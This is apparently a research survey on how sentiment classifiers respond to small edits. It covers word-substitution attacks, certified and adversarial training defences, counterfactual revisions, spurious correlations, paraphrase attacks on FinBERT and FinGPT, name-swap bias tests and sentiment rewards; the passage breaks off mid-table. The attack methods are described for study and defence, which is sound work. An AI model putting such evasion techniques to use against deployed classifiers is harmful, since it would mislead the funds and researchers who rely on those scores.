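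Newer work on substitutions covers other tasks. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) used a small classifier to find the important words in Polish texts, changed those words slightly, and gave the altered texts to larger prompted models. The changes were "unexpectedly effective" at causing errors, which suggests that words that matter to a small classifier often matter to a large model too. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) tested 23 prompted models on knowledge and reading questions after another language model had replaced words with synonyms throughout each text. Because many words changed at once, its results can't show how much any single word contributed. They also depend on how well the rewriting preserved the meaning, the same problem that Morris and colleagues found with TextFooler.

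## Training classifiers to respond correctly to small edits

Training can reduce oversensitivity by teaching a classifier to ignore edits that don't change the sentiment, or undersensitivity by teaching it to respond to edits that do. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes invariance tests, as in CheckList, for the first aim and sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that should flip the label, for the second. Most defences against word substitutions target only invariance, and some make classifiers worse at responding to edits that change the sentiment.

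### Guarantees against synonym substitutions

The obvious way to teach a classifier to ignore edits that don't change sentiment is to add edited texts to the training data with their original labels. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports trying this with 1,000 adversarial film reviews. The retrained classifier labelled nearly all of the added reviews correctly but was no more robust on test reviews. One likely reason is that the added reviews covered very few of the possible edits. If every word can change to one of a few similar words, the median IMDb review has about 10³¹ versions.

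*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) instead calculates limits on how much any combination of substitutions could change the output. Its list of substitutes, with at most eight per word, is based on the one from the 2018 study, where 92.3% of volunteers' answers about edited reviews matched the original sentiment. The method, called interval bound propagation, finds the lowest and highest value that each number in a word's embedding takes among the word and its substitutes. It then uses those ranges to calculate the lowest and highest output that each layer could produce.

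A layer that computes a weighted sum gives its highest output when every input with a positive weight is at the top of its range and every input with a negative weight is at the bottom. It gives its lowest output when these are reversed. For example, if a text consists only of the word "best", embeddings have two numbers, a and b, and the classifier's logit is 2a − b − 0.5, then the logit is highest when a is at the top of its range and b is at the bottom.

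| Word | a | b | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| best | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| better | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| finest | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| **Range** | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.3 to 1.2 |

The lower bound on the logit is 2 × 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3. This is above zero, which proves that the label is positive for all three words without testing each one. The calculated range is wider than the actual range of 0.6 to 0.9 because no word has both an a of 0.6 and a b of 0.4. This extra width can prevent a guarantee. If the formula ended in −1 instead of −0.5, all three words would still have positive logits, but the lower bound would be −0.2. In a deeper network, each layer's ranges become the next layer's inputs, and the extra width can grow with each layer.

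Jia and colleagues trained classifiers to keep these bounds on the right side. Training minimizes

(1 − λ) × L + λ × L_max,

where L is the ordinary penalty for errors, L_max is the upper bound on that penalty over all allowed substitutions, and λ sets the balance between them.

Their best classifier for IMDb, a convolutional network, labelled 75.0% of 1,000 test reviews correctly even after a search program had looked for the combination of substitutions most likely to cause an error (its adversarial accuracy). The search can miss some errors, so the true figure could be lower, but the bounds guarantee correct labels for every allowed version of 74.2% of the reviews. The same network's adversarial accuracy was 7.9% with ordinary training and 35.2% when the researchers added four randomly edited copies of each training review.

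This training lowered accuracy on unedited reviews from 89% to 81%. Whether the protection justifies that loss depends on how likely an attack is. A company that sorts ordinary customer reviews would mislabel 19% of them instead of 11%, to protect against edits that its customers have no reason to make.

When an attack on the robust network succeeded, the network was usually not very confident in its original label. It had given that label a probability above 0.7 in only 14% of these cases, compared with 92% for the ordinary network. Attacks on the robust network either succeeded after a couple of substitutions or failed, so the training had nearly eliminated errors that required more substitutions.

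The guarantee covers only the listed substitutes, not insertions. A longer list would not necessarily be better. Jia and colleagues considered giving one shared embedding to all words connected by a chain of substitutes, and found that 19,122 of 50,000 words would fall into one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Even their short list allows "better" in place of "best", and a classifier that learns to treat the two alike will be less useful for measuring how strong a sentiment is.

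### SP-Defense

Xu and colleagues, who measured how many reviews a single substituted word can flip, also designed a training method against such substitutions, SP-Defense. It continues to train a classifier on texts with one changed word and keeps the original label. There are three ways of choosing the change:

- Random augmentation replaces a random word with another random word from the vocabulary.
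- Gradient-based augmentation estimates which substitution would most reduce the probability of the correct label, and makes that one.
- Special-word augmentation replaces a random word with one that is typical of a different class.

In each training step, half of the examples receive the gradient-based change. The other half is a random mixture of unedited texts and texts with the two other kinds of edit. The table shows the results for BERT on film reviews and includes A2T, an earlier method of training on adversarial examples. The last column is the share of correctly labelled new reviews whose label the one-word attack by Xu and colleagues could flip.

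| Training | Accuracy | Robustness, training reviews | Robustness, new reviews | Flipped by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.7% | 86.4% | 77.2% | 93.5% |
| Random changes only | 87.5% | 98.2% | 80.7% | 84.2% |
| A2T | 88.3% | 90.4% | 76.2% | 69.3% |
| SP-Defense | 87.5% | 99.8% | 83.1% | 61.8% |

SP-Defense reduced the share of training reviews that the average word could flip from 13.6% to 0.2%. On new reviews, the share fell only from 22.8% to 16.9%, a drop of about a quarter. The classifier had seen many edited versions of each training review with the same label, so it had probably memorized the labels of those reviews to some extent. The result on training reviews is therefore a poor guide to how the classifier will behave in use.

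Random changes alone account for 3.5 of the 5.9 points gained on new reviews, and the more elaborate edits added the other 2.4. For DistilBERT, SP-Defense raised robustness on new reviews from 72.7% to 79.6%, but the attack flipped 73.4% of reviews afterwards, compared with 73.2% before. The training made the average word less harmful but did not reduce the success rate of an attacker who could choose the word.

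The special-word edits raise a more basic problem, because they can reverse a review's sentiment without changing its label. A word counts as special for a class if the logarithm of its frequency is more than 1 higher in another class. With natural logarithms, this means the word is more than 2.7 times as frequent there. Xu and colleagues added these edits to protect against attacks that use words outside the classifier's vocabulary, which the other two kinds of edit cannot insert. But in film reviews, the words typical of the negative class must include many ordinary sentiment words. "Superb acting and a clever script" could become "Superb acting and a dull script" and keep its positive label.

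That label is defensible, and in a review of average length (32 words), a random replacement will seldom overwrite the only sentiment word. But over many reviews, the edits weaken the connection between "dull" and negative sentiment. Suppose "dull" appears in 30 negative and 10 positive training reviews. If the edits add it to 20 more positive reviews, the counts become equal, and a classifier that only counts words will score "dull" as neutral.

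Gradient-based augmentation may do more damage, because it is applied to half of the examples and searches for the change that most increases the classifier's loss. In "A superb film", it could well replace "superb" with "terrible", which would teach the classifier that "A terrible film" is positive. Xu and colleagues don't describe any check at this step that the new sentence keeps its original meaning.

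The nearly unchanged accuracy does not rule out this problem, because most ordinary reviews contain several clues to their sentiment, and a classifier can lose some of them without changing its label. The robustness figure does not rule it out either, because it counts every change of label as a fault. Detecting the problem requires edits that reverse the sentiment.

### Whether invariance training causes undersensitivity

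*CLINE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2021) makes this comparison for another method, FreeLB. During training, FreeLB shifts the word embeddings slightly in directions that make errors more likely, while keeping the label unchanged. The paper tests classifiers on IMDb reviews edited by TextFooler, where the label should stay the same, and on a contrast set, where small edits reverse it.

| Classifier | Training | Accuracy, label should stay | Accuracy, label reversed |
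|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | ordinary | 88.7% | 89.8% |
| BERT | FreeLB | 91.9% | 87.7% |
| RoBERTa | ordinary | 93.9% | 93.0% |
| RoBERTa | FreeLB | 95.2% | 92.6% |

Both classifiers became better at ignoring TextFooler's edits but worse at classifying the reversed reviews. BERT's error rate on the reversed reviews rose from 10.2% to 12.3%. RoBERTa's rose by 0.4 points, which could be due to chance. One review that BERT got wrong only after FreeLB training praises the Muppets at length but says that this film is not worth watching for "knowledgeable adults like myself". Wang and colleagues suggest that the classifier had learned to treat the review's few negative remarks as noise.

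The effect is larger in other tasks. Chen and colleagues trained BERT with SAFER, which randomly replaces words with synonyms, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Synonym attacks succeeded on 36.6% of examples after ordinary training and on 10.6% after SAFER. Other attacks replaced one word with its opposite and succeeded if the classifier wrongly kept its label. But their success rate was higher after SAFER, rising from 57.5% to 63.3% for BERT and from 55.9% to 67.2% for RoBERTa.

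A2T had hardly any such side effect. It lowered the success rate of synonym attacks on BERT to 21.7% and left the rate for attacks using opposites at 56.5%. Undersensitivity is therefore a risk of some kinds of invariance training, perhaps mainly the stronger ones. It is a greater concern with SP-Defense than with SAFER, because SP-Defense edits whole words without requiring the replacements to be synonyms, but this is an inference from how the method works.

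Defences tested only against attacks can also look better than they are. Hauser and colleagues reduced the success rate of attacks to below 5% by training on similar edits and adding a processing step afterwards. But they also concluded that almost all of those attacks changed the meaning of the text, so a classifier that resists them does not necessarily classify text more accurately.

Training on both kinds of edit can avoid the trade-off. Chen and colleagues trained models to give a text and its synonym version similar vectors, and the text and its opposite version different ones. For BERT, the better of two versions of this method reduced the attack success rate to 25.7% for synonyms and 34.3% for opposites. Wang and colleagues used the same idea to continue RoBERTa's general pretraining, before training it on sentiment labels. On IMDb, accuracy rose slightly, from 93.9% to 94.7% on TextFooler's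 edits and from 93.0% to 93.9% on the reversed reviews.

### Reviews that people revised

People can also write the sentiment-reversing examples. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) gave each of 2,500 IMDb reviews to two crowd workers and asked them to reverse the sentiment, keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes. Workers spent about five minutes on each revision and earned $0.65 for it. The researchers kept one acceptable revision for each of 2,440 reviews. Counterfactually augmented data is training data that contains both the original texts and such revisions.

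Many workers replaced adjectives or changed a rating from 3 stars to 8. Others used hedges and downtoners, changing "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic" and "more and more intriguing" to "only slightly more intriguing". Two workers editing the same review seldom changed the same words, so many different small edits can evidently reverse a review's sentiment. Of the positions that either worker changed, both changed 25.5% on average, and this share fell from 41.6% in the shortest reviews to 16.2% in the longest.

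Kaushik and colleagues compared classifiers trained on 3,400 original reviews with classifiers trained on 1,700 originals and their 1,700 revisions. The classifiers included a support vector machine and naive Bayes, which are bag-of-words models, and ELMo, an older pretrained language model.

| Classifier | Trained on originals: originals | Trained on originals: revised | Trained on both: originals | Trained on both: revised |
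|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 85.1% | 54.3% | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| Naive Bayes | 82.4% | 48.2% | 86.1% | 91.2% |
| LSTM | 80.4% | 59.6% | 81.5% | 92.0% |
| ELMo with LSTM | 82.4% | 61.1% | 85.0% | 92.0% |
| BERT | 90.2% | 86.1% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

When trained on originals alone, the bag-of-words models scored close to chance on revised reviews, while BERT's accuracy dropped only 4 points. Adding revisions to the training data raised every classifier's accuracy on revised reviews but lowered BERT's accuracy on originals by 1.7 points. The loss on originals disappeared with more data. When trained on 19,000 originals, BERT scored 93.2% on originals with or without the 1,700 revisions, and the revisions raised its accuracy on revised reviews from 88.3% to 93.9%.

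These results are weaker evidence about negation than they may seem. Naive Bayes, a bag-of-words model that cannot handle negation, still reached 91.2% on the revised reviews. Most revisions must therefore contain enough ordinary sentiment words for a model to identify the new label without considering how words interact. To make a review positive, workers most often inserted words such as "great", "good" and "best".

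A classifier also cannot learn from this data how far a hedge should move the score, because every revision reverses the label. "Only slightly more intriguing" appears as an example of a negative text, and no pair shows a hedge that weakens praise but leaves it positive. A classifier could therefore learn that "slightly" is a negative word.

### How far the gains transfer

Outside film reviews, BERT also benefited from the revisions. Compared with training on the same number of originals, accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. The benefit was less consistent for ELMo, which lost 0.7 points on Amazon reviews and gained only 0.5 on tweets. All of these comparisons used 3,400 training texts, so they don't show whether revisions still help on other kinds of text when ordinary labelled reviews are plentiful, as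 they usually are.

The trade-off was less favourable on a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Kaushik and colleagues had workers revise pairs of sentences for this task. BERT trained on 8,300 original and revised pairs scored 67.1% on revised test pairs, compared with 55.4% for BERT trained on 8,300 original pairs. On ordinary test pairs, however, it scored 73.5%, compared with 77.8% for BERT trained only on originals.

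One possible reason is that the classifier learns to recognize revised reviews. BERT correctly classified 77.3% of film reviews as original or revised, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so it could in principle apply different rules to the two. Another is that workers who have to change as little as possible alter only a few clues, which gives the classifier few examples of the many other ways to express the opposite opinion.

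Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, similarly criticize minimal edits for producing simplistic changes. They had a language model generate looser counterfactuals, which resemble the original review but can differ from it in many words. Training on these improved sentiment classification on both familiar and new kinds of text, and in some settings it worked better than training on human revisions. However, a review and its counterfactual no longer form a minimal pair, so it is harder to tell from the data which word changed the sentiment.

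### Which word correlations are spurious

Kaushik and colleagues hoped the revisions would break spurious correlations, patterns that predict the label in the training data without being a reason for it. Their bag-of-words models had learned to treat "romantic" as positive and "horror" as negative. Workers could reverse a review's sentiment without changing such words, so in the combined data "horror" appeared about equally often with both labels and stopped predicting either.

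In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) go much further and call every correlation between a single word and a label spurious, including the one between "amazing" and positive sentiment. Their argument is that a competent reader knows that "amazing" can appear after a negator or in a sarcastic remark, and judges the whole sentence. A dataset that tests understanding should therefore satisfy

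P(positive | word) = 0.5

for every word. A bag-of-words classifier would learn nothing from such data, and only combinations of words could reveal the label.

Gardner and colleagues also explain why real datasets don't look like this. Suppose people who write examples start from balanced data but discard a negative example containing "amazing" with probability r and draw another. Then the share of positive examples among those with "amazing" becomes 1/(2 − r), or two thirds if r is 0.5. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't correct the imbalance, but makes it easier to detect. If n examples contain the word and a share p̂ of them is positive, the test statistic is

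z = (p̂ − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n).

If 60% of the examples containing a word are positive, the word's z-score is 2 when it appears in 100 examples and 20 when it appears in 10,000. A slight imbalance in a common word can therefore be clearer evidence of an artifact than a strong imbalance in a rare word.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that this definition groups words that express sentiment with words that only correlate with it. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may predict a positive label. Changing "pizza" to "movie" would leave the sentiment alone, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" would reverse it. Reviewers in another city might dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine them using "amazing" as an insult. A classifier that relies on "pizza" is therefore much more likely to fail on new texts than one that relies on "amazing".

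He also shows that correlations arise even when people collect the data without bias. Suppose 90% of positive sentences say "was great" and 10% say "wasn't disappointing", while 80% of negative sentences say "was disappointing" and 20% say "wasn't great". With equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, 82% of those with "great" are positive and 67% of those with "wasn't" are negative. Both correlations disappear only if half of the positive and half of the negative sentences contain a negator, which never comes close to happening in real reviews. Even then, adding or removing "wasn't" would reverse the sentiment, so a classifier could not ignore the word.

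Eisenstein's distinction is more useful for training because it separates words a classifier should ignore from words it should combine correctly with others. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion and adds that words of the second kind, which do affect the label, are the more common problem in language tasks. The special-word edits in SP-Defense don't make this distinction, so they treat "dull" in a film review the same way as an irrelevant word like "pizza".

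Gardner and colleagues are right that a classifier can score well by adding up sentiment words, and their balanced data would expose a classifier that does this. But *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) points out that a model able to exploit single words can also exploit some combinations of them, so those combinations would need balancing too. In sentiment data, "not good" would have to appear in positive examples as often as in negative ones, and it is hard to see what a classifier could properly learn from that.

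Deciding which words should not matter requires knowledge of the task. Eisenstein gives the example of actors' names, which should not affect the sentiment of a film review even if they predict it.

### Training on negation

In *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, Rezaei and Blanco (2025) tried to improve how a model handles negators before it learns any particular task. They collected about 6.4 million pairs of consecutive sentences from Wikipedia and wrote rules that add or remove "not", "n't" or "never" in the second sentence. In a manual check of 100 edited sentences, the rules had correctly reversed the meaning of 96.

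BERT and RoBERTa were then trained further on one or both of two tasks. In one, the model takes a sentence and predicts whether the next will contain a negator. In the other, it takes two sentences and predicts whether the second really followed the first. For example, after "The computer screen stayed blank", the true continuation is "It didn't display any images" and the false one is "It displayed some images". Neither task requires human labels.

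The main test, CondaQA, consists of questions about passages that contain negation and about three edited versions of each passage. Training on the second task raised the larger BERT's accuracy from 48.5% to 51.9%. The share of questions it answered correctly for all four versions of a passage rose from 3.6% to 11.1%. For the smaller BERT, the same training raised that share only from 3.4% to 3.6%. Combining the two tasks didn't always help.

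None of the nine benchmarks that Rezaei and Blanco used measures sentiment. The gain on sentiment classification could be smaller, because fine-tuned sentiment classifiers have already seen many negated sentences with correct labels. A researcher could test this by fine-tuning BERT on SST-2 with and without the extra training and comparing the two classifiers on negated minimal pairs.

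## Consequences in finance, bias measurement and reward signals

Mislabeling one edited review does little harm, but a classifier's errors matter more when someone acts on the scores. For example, a fund might buy shares because the news sounds positive, a researcher might use sentiment to measure bias in a language model, or a developer might train a text generator to write whatever scores well. These uses usually involve thousands of texts, so the harm depends largely on whether the errors cancel out.

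Suppose each score equals the correct score plus a fixed shift b and a random error with standard deviation σ. If the random errors are independent, the average over n texts is wrong by roughly

b ± σ/√n.

Averaging over more texts reduces errors that vary from text to text, but not a shift that the same wording causes every time. If that shift is b = 0.02 and the random errors have a standard deviation of σ = 0.3, the standard error of the average is 0.03 for 100 texts and 0.003 for 10,000, while the shift remains 0.02.

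### Paraphrases of financial news

Most financial sentiment indicators still count words from a list and only partly capture negation, according to Mavillonio, Borgioli and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring Sentiment News with Transformer-Based Language Models*. In *Sentiment Spin* (2023), Leippold used GPT-3 to rewrite financial sentences. Word-list programs misclassified nearly 99% of the negative sentences once they were rewritten, while classifiers like BERT were robust to the rewrites.

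They did much worse against an attack designed for them. In *Battle of Transformers*, Leippold and Turetken (2024) targeted FinBERT, a version of BERT fine-tuned on financial text, and FinGPT, a language model adapted to finance. The study appeared in the Journal of Banking & Finance in 2026. The figures below come from tommijohnsen's review of the study, *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*.

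For each sentence, GPT-4o writes 25 paraphrases. The attack ranks them by

(similarity to the original according to GPT-4o) / (similarity to the original according to the target classifier).

A high ratio means that GPT-4o treats the two sentences as nearly identical while the target classifier represents them quite differently. GPT-4o then checks that the sentiment is the same, and the attack tries the top three candidates. The review calls this a black-box attack, meaning one that needs only the target's outputs. Leippold and Turetken call it white-box, which is more accurate because the ratio depends on the target's internal vectors. Anyone can download FinBERT and compute these vectors, but a fund's private classifier would be harder to attack this way.

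| | FinBERT | FinGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original sentences, Financial PhraseBank | 97.2% | 99.2% |
| Accuracy on paraphrases, Financial PhraseBank | 71.0% | 78.5% |
| Labels flipped, Financial PhraseBank | 30% | 22% |
| Labels flipped, Twitter Financial News Sentiment | 54% | low forties |
| Labels flipped, SEntFiN (news headlines) | 50% | low forties |

FinBERT was trained on the Financial PhraseBank, so rewording made even familiar sentences difficult for it. The original sentences were probably also the clearest in the collection. *Can News Predict the Market?* (2026) reports the same 97.2% for FinBERT on sentences that all annotators labeled the same way, but 89.0% on the whole collection.

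The labels of the paraphrases are less certain because GPT-4o judged whether the sentiment had changed. *Decodability Is Not Validity* found that language models can be lenient judges, so some flips may be correct responses to real changes in sentiment.

*Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models* reports an even higher success rate, 93.4%, for a method that searches for damaging words and has a second program turn them into fluent text.

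### How often ordinary rewording flips a label

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, give figures that help to separate the case of an attacker, who picks the paraphrase that most misleads the classifier, from that of a journalist, who writes only one version. They used Leippold and Turetken's method to generate up to 40 paraphrases for each of 185 sentences that FinBERT had labelled correctly, then counted how many sentences had at least one paraphrase that flipped the label.

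| Paraphrases tried per sentence | Sentences flipped |
|---|---|
| 4, chosen at random | 11% |
| 25, chosen at random | 31% |
| all | 39% |

On average, a single random paraphrase flips at least a quarter as many sentences as four paraphrases do together. It therefore flips between about 3% and 11% of the sentences, far fewer than the 30% from the targeted attack. These figures are provisional because another part of the paper counts 184 flipped sentences, which would be almost all of them.

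Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also tried to predict which sentences are vulnerable. Their index is

Z = γ / √Σ,

where γ is the sentence's distance from the boundary between two labels and √Σ is how far a paraphrase can push it towards that boundary for a given change in meaning, as measured by a second language model. A low Z means that a small rewording could flip the label. Given one sentence that had a flipping paraphrase within a set distance and one that did not, the index ranked the first as more vulnerable 91% of the time. That is probably optimistic, because they computed Z from the same paraphrases whose flips it had to predict. A fund could still use such an index to decide which sentences a person should read.

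### What the financial classifiers get wrong

One of the three types of failure the review describes involves numbers without a direction word. In "Profit rose to 566 million from 515 million", the word "rose" shows that profit increased. If "reached" replaces "rose", classifiers must compare the figures to detect the increase, and they often fail to do so.

Missing direction words don't explain every failure. In the review's main example, a classifier correctly labels "Operating profit rose 10 percent to EUR 566 million from EUR 515 million" as positive. But it labels "Operating profit increased to EUR 566 million, up from EUR 515 million" as neutral, although this version has two direction words, "increased" and "up". Perhaps the missing "10 percent" matters, or perhaps the classifier learned "rose" better than "increased".

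Shrinking losses cause another type of failure. FinBERT labels a sentence positive if it says a company "narrowed its net loss", but negative if it says the loss "fell" or "dropped". A sum of word weights can't capture this interaction, because "fell" should lower the score after "profit" and raise it after "loss". A classifier that gives "fell" a mostly fixed negative effect will misclassify sentences about falling losses.

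In the third type, a trigger word outweighs its context. A forecast that sales will be between EUR 950 million and EUR 1 billion is neutral, but FinBERT labels a paraphrase negative when it says that sales will "fall between" the same two figures. This is oversensitivity because "fall" only places sales within a range, though a hurried reader might misread the phrase too.

Most of these rewrites substitute verbs, and changing a single verb can be enough to change the result. Few involve hedges or degree words, but "narrowed" and "fell" have a negation-like effect, similar to that of the polarity shifters that word lists often miss.

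### Why a flip to neutral costs less

A fund might buy a share after positive news, do nothing after neutral news, and sell short after negative news, which is a bet that the price will fall. Suppose the news is good and the price then rises by 1%.

| Classifier's label | Position | Result | Cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | buys | +1% | none |
| neutral | none | 0% | 1 point |
| negative | sells short | −1% | 2 points |

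On 100 such trades, the fund would earn 100 points with correct labels. At a flip rate of 30%, it earns 70 points if the classifier flips the 30 labels to neutral. If the classifier flips them to negative instead, the fund also loses 30 points on those trades and ends up with 40.

tommijohnsen makes this argument in favour of FinGPT, which mostly retreats to neutral. Under attack, 35% of its positive labels on the Twitter dataset and 36% on SEntFiN became neutral, while direct changes from positive to negative stayed below 11%. FinBERT made the full reversal more often, with a figure of over 20% on the Financial PhraseBank.

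A test can account for this difference by using mean absolute error. With labels coded as −1, 0 and 1, a flip to neutral counts as 1 and a flip to the opposite label as 2. *An Adversarial Attack Approach on Financial LLMs Driven by Embedding-Similarity Optimization* (Can Türetken, 2024), a master's thesis on a similar attack, reports errors of up to 0.67 for FinBERT and 0.48 for FinGPT.

The two-to-one ratio applies only to this kind of fund. A fund that never sells short holds no position after either a neutral or a negative label, so the two flips cost it the same. For a bank that monitors the news for warnings about borrowers, the expensive mistake is a negative report labeled neutral. Borrowed money can also make the loss on a wrong short position much larger than the table shows.

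### Averaging over many articles

Most funds don't trade on one sentence. klementoninvesting points out in *tripping up sentiment indicators* that an attacker would usually have to get into a fund's news feed, and considers ordinary differences in journalists' wording the more practical problem. If those differences are random, a fund that averages 50 independent articles about a company reduces the resulting error by a factor of about seven.

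But articles about the same company are not independent. If its losses shrank, most of them will report that the loss "fell" or "dropped", and the classifier will make the same mistake each time. The average score for a recovering company will then be wrong, even though the individual scores agree. Copied press releases have a similar effect. AI-written summaries, which klementoninvesting expects to become more common, may too if they use the same few phrases.

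Posts can also distort average sentiment without making the classifier less accurate. In *When bots mislead markets*, Tetik (2026) simulated bots on 1,091 financial tweets and found that one-sided posts shifted measured sentiment while the classifiers' accuracy looked stable. Accurate labels also don't guarantee a useful trading signal. In *Can News Predict the Market?*, classifiers that did very well on single sentences still had trouble predicting share prices from many articles.

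*A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* (2022) provides evidence that changing one word can cause financial losses in a related kind of system, programs that predict share prices from tweets. The attack added a tweet that quoted an existing one with a single word replaced, which caused an additional loss of 32% in a simulated portfolio. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) studied losses from manipulated headlines in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, but their edits used look-alike characters and hidden text, so the results show how easily a trading system takes in bad input rather than how it handles rewording.

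### Companies that write for machines

Companies have a reason to choose their words with sentiment programs in mind, because investors increasingly use software to process annual reports. According to NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), automated downloads of US company filings rose from 360,861 in 2003 to around 165 million in 2016.

Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?*, tested whether companies change their wording for machine readers. They used the number of automated downloads to estimate how many machine readers each company could expect. They then used a change that began in 2011, when the finance researchers Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that are negative in financial writing. Many programs adopted the list, which gave companies that wrote for machines a reason to avoid those words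 in particular.

The comparison is a difference-in-differences:

effect = (change at companies with many machine readers) − (change at companies with few).

In an invented example, negative words from the list fall from 1.6% to 1.3% of the text at the first group of companies and from 1.6% to 1.5% at the second. The effect is the first change minus the second, or −0.2 percentage points. The subtraction removes the influence of anything that affected all companies alike, such as a better economy.

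Cao and colleagues found that companies with many machine readers reduced their use of words that programs count as negative, relative to words that are negative only in dictionaries meant for human readers. Better news alone should have made both kinds of word rarer. Human investors and lawyers may have read the 2011 list too, so the design cannot rule out every other explanation. Cao's summary of the published version adds the release of BERT in 2018 as a second event, and reports a stronger response at companies that need outside financing or face less risk of lawsuits.

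In finance, the edit that matters most is replacing a word on the classifier's negative list with one that isn't on it. If the list contains "decline" but not "softer", "softer demand" avoids the penalty but means much the same to a human reader. Averaging over thousands of filings cannot remove the resulting error, because these substitutions all push the score in the same direction. Comparing companies would help if they all made these substitutions equally often, but the ones that need investors' money make them more.

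Managers may also adapt their speech. Cao and colleagues found that at companies with many machine readers, audio software rated managers' voices as more positive and excited.

### Changing only a name or identity word

A sentiment score can be unfair even when nobody chooses words strategically. "My daughter feels devastated" and "My son feels devastated" describe the same emotion, so a classifier should give them the same score. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, built the Equity Evaluation Corpus to test whether classifiers do. The corpus contains 8,640 sentences made from eleven templates, such as "The conversation with ⟨person⟩ was ⟨emotion word⟩." The ⟨person⟩ slot is filled by either a phrase such as "my aunt" or "my uncle", or one of 40 first names common among African Americans or European Americans.

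The researchers tested 219 entries to a 2018 competition. Each entry predicted, on a scale from 0 to 1, how positive a tweet was or how strongly it expressed anger, fear, joy or sadness. For gender, the researchers compared 1,584 pairs of scores per entry. For race, they compared average scores over groups of names, which reduces the influence of any one name. Because they ran 438 tests, they called a difference significant only if its p-value was below 0.05/438, or about 0.0001.

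The table shows the results by gender for the 46 entries that predicted anger. The last two columns give averages for the pairs in which the female version scored higher and for those in which the male version did.

| Result | Entries | Average gap when female scored higher | Average gap when male scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| No significant difference | 12 | 0.042 | 0.043 |
| Female versions consistently higher | 21 | 0.019 | 0.014 |
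| Male versions consistently higher | 13 | 0.010 | 0.017 |
| All | 46 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

The entries without a significant difference had the largest score gaps on individual pairs when a gender word changed, but the gaps went in both directions and nearly cancelled out. The other 34 entries had smaller, more consistent gaps. The first group may be worse for scoring a single text fairly, but the small, consistent shifts in the second group are the problem when averaging scores over many texts.

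Across all the tasks, more than 75% of the entries tended to give one group higher scores, and this was more common for race than for gender. Most gaps were small, but the largest was 0.34, a third of the scale. A first name can also suggest age or social class, and some names are rare in training data, so a gap between two groups of names may not be due to race alone.

*Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that researchers still often use the corpus to test sentiment and toxicity classifiers. The sizes of the effects measured in 2018 don't carry over to newer classifiers, because many of the competition's entries combined word lists with older networks such as LSTMs, so each classifier needs its own measurement. Name swaps test only how a classifier responds to the people a text mentions, so they would not reveal the fault named in the title of *Automatic Classifiers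 Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, which concerns the people who write the texts.

### Sentiment scores as a measure of a language model's bias

A researcher can test a language model for bias by having it write about two groups of people and comparing the average sentiment of the texts. The measured gap is then

measured gap = (gap in the writing) + (gap in the classifier).

Suppose a language model writes exactly the same things about women and men, but the classifier scores texts with female words 0.02 higher. The measured gap will be about 0.02. If scores vary from text to text with a standard deviation of 0.3, the statistical evidence for this false gap depends on the number of texts:

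| Texts per group | Measured gap | Standard error | Gap / standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.042 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.013 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 4.7 |

With 100 texts the researcher would see nothing unusual. With 10,000, the result would look like overwhelming evidence of bias in the language model, even though the classifier causes the entire gap. The shift can also go in the opposite direction to a real bias and hide it.

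A researcher can check for this by scoring every text both as written and with the identity words swapped ("she" changed to "he" or the reverse), then averaging the two scores. If the classifier adds b₁ for female words and b₂ for male ones, every average includes the same added amount, (b₁ + b₂)/2, which cancels when the researcher subtracts one group's average from the other's. This works only if each amount is about the same in every context, and some texts, such as one about a pregnancy, don't make sense after the swap.

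Hedges create a different risk because a classifier can miss them. If a language model tends to write "he is a good engineer" but "she may be a good engineer", readers will notice the weaker praise. VADER ignores "may" and gives both sentences 0.44, so it measures no gap, and collecting more texts won't change that. A classifier can therefore measure bias only if its scores stay the same when an identity word changes and fall when a hedge weakens the praise.

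### Sentiment scores as training rewards

Developers have also used sentiment classifiers to train text generators, for instance to write positive film reviews. The generator writes a text, the classifier scores it, and training makes high-scoring texts more likely. To keep the language natural, training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original generator. If p₀(y) is the original probability of text y and r(y) its reward, the best possible result of this training is

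p(y) ∝ p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Two texts that were equally likely at first end up with probabilities in the ratio e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference between their rewards.

Suppose a generator is equally likely to write "The film is good" and "The film might be good". The table uses β = 1 and the invented logits from the earlier comparison of hedges (3 without "might" and 1 with it).

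| Reward | Reward gap | Share of "might be good" after training |
|---|---|---|
| Logit, classifier responds to "might" | 2 | 12% |
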